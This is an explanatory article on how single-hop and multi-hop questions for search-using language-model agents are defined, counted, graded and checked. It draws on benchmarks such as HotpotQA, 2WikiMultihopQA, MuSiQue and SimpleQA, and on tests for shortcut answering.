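# Single-hop and multi-hop questions for language-model agents that combine information across sources

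## What is the difference between a single-hop and a multi-hop question?

A single-hop question can be answered from one source, such as a document, a web page, a database record or the output of a software tool. A multi-hop question requires reasoning that combines facts from two or more sources. "What type of church stood in Amherst, Victoria, by 1857?" is single-hop because the encyclopedia article on Amherst contains the answer. Asking for the theological perspective of that type of church makes the question multi-hop, because the Amherst article gives the type of church and a different article describes its theology. A hop is one step from a known item to a new fact needed for the answer.

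Researchers were writing multi-hop questions well before language models could search for themselves. HotpotQA, a large collection of such questions based on Wikipedia, dates from 2018. The distinction between single-hop and multi-hop questions began to matter more in practice with language-model agents, which are language models that work in a loop, calling tools such as a search engine and reading the results before taking the next step. Test makers often use the number of hops to measure how hard a question is for agents, assuming that a longer chain of facts is harder to follow.

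### How an agent works through a question

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the loop a form that many agents still follow. In each round, the model writes out some reasoning (a thought), calls a tool (an action), and receives the text the tool returns (an observation). At step *t*, the agent chooses its next action from a policy π(*a*<sub>t</sub> | *c*<sub>t</sub>), a probability distribution over actions given the context *c*<sub>t</sub>, which is the record of everything it has done and read so far. A thought adds to this context but has no effect on the outside world.

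Yao and colleagues' agent had three actions, all on Wikipedia. *Search* returns the first five sentences of the page with a given name, or five similar names if no such page exists. *Lookup* returns the next sentence on the page that contains a given string, much like Ctrl+F in a browser, and *finish* submits the answer. They deliberately kept these tools weak to force the model to find information by explicit reasoning. Tools have since improved a great deal. In *CMASS*, Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested agents that could rank results from 553 million documents and open any of them in full, but these agents still alternated between searching and reading.

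The Amherst question comes from a set of chains that You, Yu and Zhang (2026) built from Wikipedia in *AgenticRAGTracer*. An agent with the three ReAct actions would first search for "Amherst, Victoria". If the opening sentences do not mention a church, the agent can look up "1857" to find the sentence that does, then finish with "Wesleyan (Methodist)".

For the two-hop version, the agent also starts with Amherst, the only name in the question. It cannot yet search for the theology because that query needs the word "Wesleyan", which the question doesn't contain. After reading the Amherst article, it can search for "Wesleyanism" and find the link to Arminianism, which is the answer. The Wesleyan church is the bridge entity, the unnamed thing that the agent must identify first and that connects one source to the next. The agent can write its first query from the question alone, but the query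 about theology also depends on the first observation. An agent could guess the denomination, since colonial Victoria had only a handful of common ones and a few tries would probably hit the right one. Guessing is much less promising when the bridge is one footballer or one chemical compound among thousands.

You et al. add two steps to the same chain, asking which Dutch Reformed theologian's ideas the perspective is based on (Jacobus Arminius), and then where he gave a series of sermons on the Epistle to the Romans (Amsterdam).

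### The shapes a question can take

The Amherst chain is a sequential question, in which each search depends on the answer to the one before. In a parallel question, the agent can look up the facts in any order and then compare or combine them. For example, You et al. ask whether the star Omega Persei or the star HD 195564 has the higher effective temperature. The question names both stars, so an agent could send both searches at once. It would then compare the results, 4,586 K for Omega Persei and 5,421 K for HD 195564.

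Other questions use intersection, giving several conditions that each fit many candidates but together fit only one. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) includes a question that refers to "the Danish boxer who competed in both the 1960 and 1964 Summer Olympics". This boxer is the one person on both the list of Denmark's boxers at the 1960 Games and the list for 1964. An agent can start from either list, but it has to keep a set of names for the next step instead of a single one.

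Collection questions require every item that meets a condition. Cheng and colleagues ask which of the films written by the creator of *The Sopranos* came out first. The agent has to identify the creator, gather the films and compare their dates. The answer is *Grave of the Vampire*, but missing one film can change the result. In some tests, the answer is the list itself. OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to many companies' models, runs one called DeepSearchQA, with 900 questions, in which a response counts only if it contains every item and nothing extra. In August 2026, the best configuration, which used Claude Opus 5, scored 77.0%. OpenRouter reported a best score of 84.0% on WideSearch, where the agent fills in a table and earns credit for partial matches. Comparing the two scores is unwise, if only because the tests give credit differently.

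Real questions mix parallel and sequential steps. You et al. start with the star comparison, whose lookups can run in parallel, then add a sequential chain that asks which spacecraft measured the hotter star's parallax (Hipparcos) and how many entries the Hipparcos catalogue has (118,218).

### Single-hop datasets, and how graders mark an answer

Researchers who train search agents mostly label their test sets single-hop or multi-hop by convention. *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (2026) uses a typical grouping, with Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA as single-hop and HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle as multi-hop. Natural Questions (2019) consists of queries that people typed into Google, and TriviaQA (2017) consists of quiz questions.

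By 2024 strong models did so well on both that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues called them saturated and released a replacement, SimpleQA, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). SimpleQA has 4,326 short questions with one undisputed answer each, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Human trainers wrote the questions while looking at answers from four OpenAI models, usually versions of GPT-4, and kept a question only if at least one of the four got it wrong. A second trainer then had to reach the same answer independently. Wei and colleagues estimate from a further check of 1,000 questions that about 3% of the dataset is faulty.

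Scores on all these datasets depend on the marking rule. Exact match counts an answer as right only if it equals the reference answer after simple clean-up, such as removing capitals and punctuation. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If *P* is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, and *R* the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, then F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). If the reference is "Wesleyan Methodist church", the answer "Wesleyan church" gets zero by exact match and 0.8 by F1, though most people would accept it. The wrong answer "Presbyterian church" gets 0.4 by F1 because it shares the word "church" with the reference.

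Hence the move to grading by a model, in which a second language model compares the response with the reference. Wei and colleagues had theirs mark each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, where a correct response must contain the full reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. They read 300 graded responses by hand and disagreed with two. (They also report an "F-score", which is unrelated to word overlap: it is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly.)

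The choice of scoring rule can change a result by more than 20 points. For one set of GPT-5 answers to two-hop sequential questions, You et al. report 48.4% by exact match, 59.0% by F1 and 70.0% by a model grader. Model graders are usually more lenient, but not always. For Search-R1, a small model trained to search, the same grader gave 12.5% on four-hop comparison questions where exact match gave 15.6%, so the grader must have rejected some exact matches. Older results need particular care because many use only exact match. In a sample of their agent's failures on HotpotQA, Yao et al. found that 29% were correct answers worded differently from the reference answer.

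A grader that relies on a reference answer will mark some correct answers wrong if the reference is too narrow. In SimpleQuestions, an older single-hop dataset, each question comes from one database record. If the question is "name a film directed by X", any film by that director should count, but the dataset accepts only the one in the record. *Delegate or Pay* (2026) re-examined 261 questions on which an agent had missed the recorded answer and found that the agent had given a valid answer to 168 of them. On questions with more than 100 candidate answers, 80.8% of the agent's answers were valid, but only 9.0% matched the record.

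### What search does to single-hop scores

In 2024, the best model that Wei and colleagues tested on SimpleQA, OpenAI's o1-preview, answered 42.7% of the questions correctly in a closed-book test, with no search or documents. *Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (June 2026) reports that the models it covers had a mean accuracy on SimpleQA of 30.8% without search and 87.7% with their native search. If about 3% of the questions are faulty, the realistic maximum is about 97%, so search provides most of the possible improvement.

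*iAgentBench* (2026) also suggests that the difficulty of SimpleQA lies mainly in getting the right page. It compares SimpleQA with HotpotQA and a new set of questions about widely followed topics. When models can retrieve documents, SimpleQA becomes the easiest of the three for most models. SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned successor, has the same kind of question. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page describes 1,000 factual questions, most of them with a date, person, number or place as the answer.

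Small models do worse, even with search. In *Plan Before Search* (2026), Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, averaged 50.4% by exact match and 58.4% by F1 over Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA after training with an earlier method called AutoRefine.

### Sources, steps, searches and difficulty

People often use "number of hops" loosely to mean how many sources a question needs, how many reasoning steps it takes, how many searches the agent makes, or how hard the question is. These measures don't always match, even in simple cases.

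| Question | Sources needed | Reasoning steps | Must one search wait for another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which type of church stood in Amherst by 1857? | 1 | 1 | No |
| What is the theological perspective of that type of church? | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Which star is hotter, Omega Persei or HD 195564? | 2 | 3 (two look-ups and a comparison) | No |
| Who became White House Chief of Staff when Elaine Duke took over Homeland Security? | 1 | 2 | No |

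Unlike the star question, which needs two sources but no chain, the question about Elaine Duke is a chain inside one document. You et al. watched an agent answer this question, which comes from HotpotQA. The agent planned three searches: one for the date on which Duke took office, one for the person who became Chief of Staff on that date, and one to confirm that this person was born in 1950, a detail in the question's original wording. The first search returned the article on Duke, which states in a single sentence that she became acting Secretary on the day John F. Kelly became Chief of Staff. The agent then stopped and gave the right name without checking the birth year. This is a single-hop question on the definition used here, although HotpotQA labels it multi-hop.

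Extra sources do not add hops if they only repeat the same fact. For example, Wei and colleagues required at least two different websites to support every SimpleQA answer to check its accuracy, but the questions are still single-hop.

The number of searches depends on the agent as much as on the question. Cheng and colleagues turn "What is the birthplace of John Lennon" into "What is the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse", which adds a hop, but a model that remembers the marriage can go straight to Lennon's birthplace. Most agents instead search more than they need to. *SimpleWikiSearch* (2026) records how often a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, searched per question: 2.7 times on PopQA, where one good search should be enough, 3.5 on 2WikiMultihopQA, 5.5 on HotpotQA and 9.6 on MuSiQue. Part of the MuSiQue figure reflects unsuccessful searching, as the model submitted an answer to only 68% of those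 questions. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues gave three models the same 204 questions adapted from HotpotQA. GPT-6.1 Sol made 6.7 tool calls per question, counting both searches and page reads, and reached 94.6% accuracy, while Qwen 3.5 9B made 17.0 and reached 70.1%.

Difficulty matches the number of hops least closely of all. Access to a search engine raised scores on SimpleQA from about 31% to about 88%, though the number of hops stayed the same. Obscurity also makes questions harder. Cheng and colleagues assembled a closed-book test of single facts, all of them in Wikipedia, by keeping only questions that five open models had failed. In December 2025, leading models scored between 15.8% (Grok 4 Fast) and 76.4% (Gemini 3 Pro) on it. The small Qwen3-4B agent also did slightly better on Bamboogle, a multi-hop set, than on the supposedly simpler Natural Questions, with 46.0% against 43.5%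 by exact match. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so the gap could be chance, but if hops alone decided difficulty, we would expect the agent to score clearly higher on Natural Questions.

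## How do benchmarks count hops and build multi-hop questions?

Hop counts can't measure difficulty unless people agree on what a hop is, and there is no agreed definition. *Multi-hop Question Answering* (2022), a survey, calls the definition ambiguous because a hop can be a move between documents in a large collection, or between sections or paragraphs in one long document. Another survey, *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023), counts hops as the number of separate contexts a reader needs, regardless of how many inferences are involved. In practice, benchmark makers tend to count whatever they built the questions from, such as paired documents or facts in a database.

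### Counting documents: HotpotQA

Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) collected the 112,779 questions in *HotpotQA* from crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In a pilot, they gave workers arbitrary sets of paragraphs, but most sets suggested no sensible question that would join the paragraphs. They therefore mapped the hyperlinks in the opening paragraphs of English Wikipedia articles and showed each worker the openings of two linked articles. The bridge entity is usually the subject of the article the link points to. For example, a worker could use the link from Radiohead to Thom Yorke to ask when the singer of Radiohead was born. The researchers reserved about a quarter of the questions for comparisons between two items from the same list, such as two basketball players.

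Workers also marked the sentences they relied on. Every question comes with exactly two gold paragraphs, which is why people call HotpotQA a two-hop dataset, but the number of marked sentences varies. One question asks for the earlier band of the Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the album *Apple* came out. The answer, Malfunkshun, rests on five marked sentences across two paragraphs, so counting sentences would make this a five-hop question.

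The two-paragraph label means that workers wrote the question from two paragraphs, but a reader may not need both to answer it. Yang and colleagues read 100 questions from the development and test sets and judged that about 6% needed only one paragraph. They had already moved 18,089 questions into an "easy" training subset because the workers who wrote them mostly produced single-hop questions.

HotpotQA has two settings. In the distractor setting, the model receives the two gold paragraphs mixed with eight distractors. In the full-wiki setting, it has to find the gold paragraphs among the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. The 2018 baseline model's F1 on bridge questions fell from 59.1 in the distractor setting to 30.4 in the full-wiki setting, while on comparison questions it fell only from 55.1 to 50.7. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to comparison questions usually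 naming both articles' subjects. All four scores are for two-hop questions, so hop count can't explain the variation.

In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) later formalized the document rule by defining a hop as a reasoning step that takes evidence from a distinct document. The number of hops therefore equals the number of different documents used, however much the model takes from each. They applied this definition to HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, which chains single-hop questions together. Annotators classifying errors in models' reasoning agreed more often after the definition was introduced. However, Yadav and colleagues sharpened the error categories at the same time, so the definition may explain only part of the improvement.

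### Counting links in a knowledge graph: 2WikiMultihopQA

Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, generated the 192,606 questions of 2WikiMultihopQA by applying templates to Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. These triples form a knowledge graph, in which each triple is a link (or edge) between two items. One triple gives Summit Entertainment as the distributor of *La La Land*, and another gives Bernd Eichinger as a founder of Summit Entertainment. A template joins the two into a question about who founded the company that distributed the film. The dataset stores the triples behind every question, so anyone can count the links.

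The software kept a chain only if the first article's Wikipedia summary mentioned the bridge entity but not the answer, and the second article's summary mentioned the answer. This yielded 86,979 "compositional" questions like the one about *La La Land*. A further 57,989 questions compare two items, and 40,160 "bridge-comparison" questions compare facts at the ends of two chains, such as the birth dates of two films' directors.

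The remaining 7,478 "inference" questions each use one of 28 logical rules, such as the rule that a father's father is a grandfather. The number of links in such a question depends on which relations the database contains. A solver follows two "father" links to find the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter, but would need only one link if Wikidata had a "grandfather" relation.

Most questions in 2WikiMultihopQA have two gold paragraphs, but its bridge-comparison questions have four. *Locate Then Ask* (2022) accordingly describes the dataset as 2- to 4-hop and HotpotQA as 2-hop, although the chains that Ho and colleagues built for 2WikiMultihopQA have only two links.

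Automatic construction also introduces errors, because the software checks that an article contains the right name but not that it states the right relation. For example, Wikidata lists Hrant Dink as the spouse of Rakel Dink, but the sentence the software found only describes her as head of the Hrant Dink Foundation. Ho and colleagues filtered out many such cases, then examined 100 training questions by hand and still found eight in which the text didn't support a link from the database. For those questions, the hop count is higher than the number of links a reader can follow in the text.

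*HopRefusalBench* (2026) still uses the link rule, in a strict version that counts a link only if the question's wording forces a solver to follow it. If the hidden path has four links but the final question requires only the first two, the question has two hops.

### Counting pieces of evidence: MultiHop-RAG

*MultiHop-RAG* (Tang and Yang, 2024) is a benchmark for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches passages from a collection and a language model answers from them. The collection has 609 news articles published between September 26 and December 26, 2023, after the training cutoffs of several models then in wide use. A small model picked out sentences that state facts or opinions, and GPT-4 rewrote each one as a self-contained claim and named its topic and main entity. Tang and Yang then put claims with the same topic or entity into groups of two to four, and GPT-4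 wrote a query that drew on every claim in the group.

Of the 2,556 queries, 1,078 need two pieces of evidence, 779 need three and 398 need four. The other 301 have no answer in the collection and test whether a model will invent one.

Tang and Yang call the shared item a "bridge-entity", but it often isn't a bridge in the sense used so far. For example, one query asks whether *Fortune* linked the Federal Reserve's interest-rate rises to past conditions while *The Sydney Morning Herald* linked the Fed's future decisions to incoming data. The query names the Federal Reserve and both newspapers, so a system can look for the two articles in either order. The 816 "inference" queries leave the entity unnamed, but they describe it through several claims at once, so they are closer to intersection questions than to chains. A fourth piece of evidence therefore usually gives the system more to look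 up without lengthening any chain.

### What the three datasets are used for in 2026

HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA are still standard in 2026, mainly for comparing retrieval methods and ways of training small search agents. *KGCaRe* (2026), for example, uses 500 HotpotQA questions to test a method that builds a knowledge graph from text and retrieves from it. Neither dataset separates the strongest models well any more. *DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) describes both, along with MuSiQue, as made for an earlier generation of models and increasingly solvable. GPT-6.1 Sol's high score on questions adapted from HotpotQA fits that description.

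MultiHop-RAG seems to be used less in 2026, and it isn't one of the test sets usually grouped together for evaluating search agents. Earlier work used it to test retrieval from a fixed collection. *Multi-Meta-RAG* (2024) uses a language model to extract metadata that narrows down the database before the search, which suits queries that name a specific newspaper.

### Depth, width and operations

Newer benchmarks often combine several chains in one question, so the link rule also has to specify how to count hops across chains. *CrossModalQA* (2026), which mixes images and text, counts the longest path from any piece of evidence to the answer. Going from a picture to the thing it shows counts as one hop, and so does going from that thing to another. Most of its questions have three or four hops.

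*VistaHop* (He, Yue and colleagues, 2026) instead adds up the steps in all of a question's chains. Its 600 image-based questions average 14.92 steps, but 462 of them combine two or more chains, and the 1,330 chains average between six and seven steps each. Much of the total therefore comes from having several chains per question.

The agents that He and colleagues tested averaged 7.96 tool calls per question when all tools were available. This is about half the number of steps, partly because the agents were limited to ten rounds.

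Some rules count operations or tool calls instead of sources or links. In *OMHBench* (2025), a three-hop question applies three operations in sequence to a set of tables. Comparing or ranking counts as an operation, even though it may need no new information. VAKRA counts chained tool calls. AgentHop keeps the depth of a path separate from the number of papers the agent has to find.

Benchmarks can also count the simpler questions, or sub-questions, into which a question can be split. *DocHop-QA* (Park, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) gives the average numbers of hops and sub-questions for seven datasets. HotpotQA averages 2.0 hops but only 1.42 sub-questions, and Loong, a set of questions about long documents, averages 10.18 hops and 3.25 sub-questions. The two counts can also rank datasets differently. The paper's own dataset of questions about biomedical articles averages more hops than MEQA,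 a set of questions about events (4.63 against 2.53), but slightly fewer sub-questions (2.46 against 2.53).

Lee and colleagues use questions that combine searching with calculation. They measure a question's complexity as *E* + *P*, where *E* is the number of entities the agent must identify and *P* is the number of kinds of property it must look up for each. If the agent must identify the mountain Zugspitze from clues and then look up its elevation, the question scores 1 + 1 = 2, however many links the clues involve. Across 354 questions, the average is 2.9 on this index and 7.6 in graph links. Their security questions score higher on the index than their financial ones (3.4 against 2.9) but have about half as many links (5.4 against 10.3).

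### Declared hop counts

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) uses a more cautious term, declared hop count, for the number of linked look-ups that the designer assigned to a question. The audit tests agents with 41 questions on a synthetic "data room", a folder of invented finance and insurance documents. Eight questions have a declared hop count of two, nine have three, seventeen have four and seven have five. Sánchez calls the count a design label and says the audit has not shown that a question can't be answered from fewer documents.

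Sánchez did check the wording of the 41 questions, and none gives away its steps by telling the agent to identify one thing and then use it to find another. A question worded that way wouldn't show whether the agent can work out the steps itself. However, the check doesn't confirm the hop counts, because a question that hides its steps can still have a shorter route to the answer.

An appendix to the audit gives some reason to doubt the declared hop counts. It compares each declared count with a chain inferred from the question's wording. One question has a declared count of five, but its inferred chain has only one link, which matches the company in a tender offer to the issuer of some first-lien debt. Another question has a declared count of three and an inferred chain of three links. Nobody has checked the inferred chains against the documents, so the error in the first example may be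 in the chain rather than the declared count.

Most published hop counts are declared counts in this sense, including HotpotQA's count of two. Some teams ask people to check the counts. In *NovelHopQA* (2025), a set of questions about novels, human validators judged that about 95% of the questions they saw needed exactly the stated number of steps. This is better evidence than a label alone, though a validator can miss a shortcut that a model finds.

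### One question, three totals

Ho and colleagues' dataset includes a question about whether the directors of the films *FAQ: Frequently Asked Questions* and *The Big Money* come from the same country. The articles on the films name the directors, Carlos Atanes and John Paddy Carstairs. The articles on the directors describe Atanes as Spanish and Carstairs as British, so the answer is no.

| Counting rule | What counts in this question | Hops |
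|---|---|---|
| Distinct documents, as in Yadav and colleagues | Two articles on films and two on directors | 4 |
| Longest chain of links, as in *CrossModalQA* | Film to director, director to country | 2 |
| Operations in sequence, as in *OMHBench* | Find the directors, find their countries, compare | 3 |

The count of three treats finding both directors as one operation, and counting every look-up separately would give five. The count of four documents would fall to two, for the same question, if the two film articles also gave the directors' nationalities. An agent on the live Wikipedia site may therefore need fewer documents than the benchmark counts, because it can read full pages, while 2WikiMultihopQA uses only the article summaries.

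### Comparing scores across benchmarks

Benchmarks count hops differently, so their "3-hop" scores can't be compared directly. Three hops may mean three news articles that an agent can look up in any order, three links that it must follow one after another, or two look-ups and a comparison. If an agent scores 80% on one benchmark's three-hop questions and 60% on another's, the gap may be due entirely to how the benchmarks count hops.

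Even benchmarks that count hops by the same rule can produce very different scores. Comparison questions in HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA both come with two gold paragraphs and, in the distractor setting, eight distractors. Yang and colleagues' baseline reached an F1 of 55.1 on HotpotQA's comparison questions, while the modified version that Ho and colleagues trained reached 27.9 on those in 2WikiMultihopQA. Crowd workers wrote the HotpotQA questions, while the 2WikiMultihopQA questions were generated from templates. Both teams also limited their test sets to questions that an earlier model had failed to answer, but they used different models to select them.

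He and colleagues recounted the hops in their benchmark and five others by a common rule before comparing them. Under this rule, 74.3% of their own questions have ten or more steps, compared with 3.7% in BrowseComp-V3, another image-based search test. This is fairer than comparing the published counts, but the rule adds up the steps in parallel chains, which favors a benchmark like theirs that builds most of its questions by joining chains. Counting only the longest chain in each question would probably narrow the gap.

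Hop counts are safer to compare within one benchmark, as long as the questions are otherwise alike. In 2WikiMultihopQA, the questions differ in type as well, because all those built on four paragraphs are bridge-comparison questions. If a model does worse on them than on two-paragraph questions, the cause could be the extra documents, the added comparison or both.

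## How can one check that a question needs more than one source?

Someone who writes a question from two articles can easily miss that one of them is enough to answer it. The most direct check is to remove a source and see whether a reader or a model can still answer. In 2019, two research teams tested HotpotQA by limiting what a model could read at once, and both found that many of its questions didn't need two paragraphs.

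### When one paragraph is enough

One HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal that the Lomako Yokokala nature reserve was set up to protect. The reader is meant to learn from the article on the reserve that the animal is the bonobo, then look up the bonobo's former name, "pygmy chimpanzee". In the distractor setting, however, only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can find the answer there without reading about the reserve. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to argue that whether a question needs several hops depends on the documents supplied as well as on the question.

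Min and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to read each of the ten paragraphs separately and produce an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. The program took the answer from the paragraph with the lowest score. The model could not combine paragraphs, yet it reached an F1 of 67.1, close to the 69.8 of the best system on the public leaderboard. When the researchers cut each question down to five words starting from the question word, F1 fell only to 52.1. For the bonobo question, those words are "What is the former name", which indicate little beyond the type of answer.

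People could often answer with only one of the two gold paragraphs too. On 200 bridge questions, graduate students scored 87.4 F1 with all ten paragraphs, and a different group scored 82.1 F1 when the gold paragraph without the answer was removed.

Min and colleagues then read 100 bridge questions to find out why. Only 27 needed both gold paragraphs. Another 35 had weak distractors, as in the bonobo case, and might need both if the other paragraphs offered rival answers. In 26, part of the question was redundant. One asks which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures, but the company had only one founder, so a reader can ignore the description. Eight were plain single-hop questions, and the remaining four had faulty answers. The 6% that HotpotQA's makers had estimated is close to the 8% that were plain single-hop questions, but it does not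 cover the questions with weak distractors or redundant parts.

Comparison questions held up better. The one-paragraph model did little better than chance on most of them.

Harder distractors helped less than one might expect. Min and colleagues chose as distractors the eight paragraphs that their model rated most likely to contain the answer, and its F1 dropped from 67.1 to 46.8. Retraining the model on distractors of the same kind brought its F1 back up to 60.1. The new distractors had lowered the original model's score without making most of the questions depend on two sources.

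Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested a model that scored every sentence separately and picked the one most likely to contain the answer. It was right for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, against 5.4% for a random choice, and for 66.1% of questions in WikiHop, a multiple-choice dataset. This is partly because questions share words with the sentences that answer them. For example, a question about the city where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office closely resembles the sentence "The Oberoi Group is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi". Finding the right sentence is easier than giving the answer, so these figures probably overstate how many questions such a model could solve.

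Chen and Durrett also tested a model that was given only the question and the answer options, without the passages. It scored 59.7% on WikiHop, where the best published system in their comparison scored 64.8%. They then turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test by mixing each correct answer with nine random names from the documents. The model without passages scored 68.0%, and the best model they trained on this version with passages scored 70.0%. They advised makers of multiple-choice tests to run this no-passage baseline before claiming that a test measures multi-hop reasoning.

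### Disconnected reasoning and the DiRe test

These experiments show that a restricted model can score well, but a model that sees all the paragraphs might still combine them properly. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, looked for a way to measure how much of any model's score could come from shortcuts.

Disconnected reasoning means reaching the answer by handling separate parts of the evidence independently, without using information from one part to select or interpret another. For example, to answer "Which country became independent when the Cold War started?", a model should find the year in one fact (1947) and use it to pick the country from another (India). But if the documents mention only one country gaining independence at a stated time, the model can pick India without knowing when the Cold War began.

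For a question with two gold facts, *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub>, the DiRe test works as follows:

1. Remove *f*<sub>1</sub> from the documents, ask the question, and record the model's answer and its confidence.
2. Put *f*<sub>1</sub> back, remove *f*<sub>2</sub>, and ask again.
3. Keep the answer that the model gave with more confidence.
4. Compare this answer with the reference. If it is correct, the model could have answered by disconnected reasoning, because neither run had both facts and nothing passed between the runs.

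The test caps the disconnected part of a question's original score at the score of the combined answer. With *n* gold facts, it tries all 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> − 1 ways of dividing them into two groups (seven ways for four facts), and success on any one is enough.

XLNet, a large model of the period, had an F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA, but by this test only 17.5 of those points required connecting the two facts. A much simpler 2018 baseline gained about as many points by connecting the facts, so most of XLNet's lead came from better disconnected reasoning, meaning reasoning that doesn't connect them. To check the method, Trivedi and colleagues also applied it to a version of XLNet that read one paragraph at a time. It correctly attributed nearly all of that version's score to disconnected reasoning.

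The 17.5 points may be an underestimate because, as Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge, the test penalizes a model that already knows the missing fact. A model that remembers when the Cold War began can still properly connect that date to India after the researchers delete the sentence that states the date.

"Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?" proposes a harder version of the task. The model sees the same question with all the facts needed to answer it and with some of them missing. It must recognize when the evidence is insufficient, and it gets no credit if it misjudges any version. This change lowered the F1 that XLNet could reach by disconnected reasoning, which means answering without combining the facts, from 59.8 to 40.7.

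### MuSiQue: making each step depend on the last

The same researchers then built *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021), a dataset designed to prevent disconnected reasoning. They begin with a calculation. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it completes a chain of *k* steps with probability at most *p*<sup>*k*</sup>, assuming the steps are independent. If it can answer the last step without the earlier ones with probability *r*, this shortcut works equally often however long the chain is. With *p* = 0.9, a four-step chain succeeds about 66% of the time, so a shortcut that works 70% of the time does better. A good dataset therefore needs *r* to be well below *p*<sup>*k*</sup>.

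MuSiQue builds multi-hop questions from single-hop questions in five existing datasets based on Wikipedia. It joins two questions only if the answer to the first is a named entity that appears in the second and the two questions come from different paragraphs. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba) become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

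The main filter hides the bridge entity. A trained model sees "Who succeeded ___?" along with the gold paragraph and nine distractors. If it still finds Pohamba, the second question doesn't depend on the first, and the pair goes. Let *M*(*q*; *C*) be the model's answer to question *q* given documents *C*. The full requirement, which they call the MuSiQue condition, has two parts:

- For every step *i* that depends on an earlier step *j*, *M*(*q*<sub>i</sub> with *a*<sub>j</sub> hidden; *C*) ≠ *a*<sub>i</sub>.
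- For every step *i*, *M*(*q*<sub>i</sub>; no documents) ≠ *a*<sub>i</sub>.

In practice, they applied the second part only to the first question of each pair. They also used cut-offs on average F1, and on whether the model found the gold paragraph, instead of requiring an exact mismatch. Only 26.5% of the second questions passed, compared with 74.5% of the first.

Trivedi and colleagues linked the surviving pairs into chains and branching structures of two to four hops, and crowd workers turned each into a single question. This produced 24,814 questions: 16,899 with two hops, 5,910 with three and 2,005 with four. Each question comes with 20 paragraphs, including distractors that aren't needed to answer it. The distractors are supporting paragraphs for other single-hop questions in the pool, so the needed paragraphs don't stand out by their style or subject. The training questions share no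 single-hop question, answer or paragraph with the test questions.

A second version of the dataset pairs every question with an unanswerable copy. The copy has the same wording, but its paragraphs lack the answer to one of the steps. A system gets credit only if it identifies which of the two is answerable and answers it. A model limited to one paragraph scored 35.7 F1 on the ordinary test set and 2.3 on the paired version.

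Trivedi and colleagues compared the ordinary version of MuSiQue with training samples of the same size from the older datasets. The one-paragraph model scored 64.8 F1 on HotpotQA, 60.1 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 32.0 on MuSiQue. Disconnected reasoning could reach 68.8, 63.4 and 37.8 F1 on the same datasets. Much of MuSiQue's improvement over the older datasets comes from the filter based on hiding the bridge entity. Without that filter, the one-paragraph model scored 59.2.

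However, MuSiQue is also harder when models have all the paragraphs. In that setting, the type of model used for the DiRe scores reached 79.5 F1 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 47.3 on MuSiQue. Disconnected reasoning could therefore reach about 80% of the full score on both datasets. A model can gain far fewer points through shortcuts on MuSiQue, but these figures don't show that shortcuts make up a smaller share of the score it can reach.

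### The remove-one-source test

Newer benchmarks often apply a simpler test to the whole question, with a language model as the judge. Let *E* = {*e*<sub>1</sub>, …, *e*<sub>n</sub>} be the gold evidence, *a* the correct answer, and *M*(*q*, *S*) the model's answer to question *q* when it has only the sources in *S*. The question passes if all three conditions hold:

1. **No evidence:** *M*(*q*, ∅) ≠ *a*.
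2. **All the evidence:** *M*(*q*, *E*) = *a*.
3. **One piece missing:** *M*(*q*, *E* − {*e*<sub>i</sub>}) ≠ *a* for every *i* from 1 to *n*.

Testing a question with *n* sources takes *n* + 2 runs. *Demystifying Deep Search* (2025) uses the test in this form to build the WebDetective benchmark, with Qwen3-235B as the judge. You et al. applied the same conditions to their own questions, using GPT-4o-mini by default.

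Their two-hop question about the theology of the church in Amherst needs four runs:

| Articles supplied | Required result | How a model could break the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any answer except Arminianism | It guesses the denomination and knows its theology |
| Amherst and Wesleyanism | Arminianism | It misreads one of the articles |
| Amherst only | Any answer except Arminianism | It remembers that Wesleyans are associated with Arminianism |
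| Wesleyanism only | Any answer except Arminianism | It picks the theology that the article mentions |

The last row has the same problem as the bonobo example. If a model is given only the Wesleyanism article and asked for a theological perspective, Wesleyanism is an obvious guess, even if the model knows nothing about Amherst. The question passed the checks used by You and colleagues, but a model with better recall, or one more willing to guess, might answer it from that article alone, and the question would then fail.

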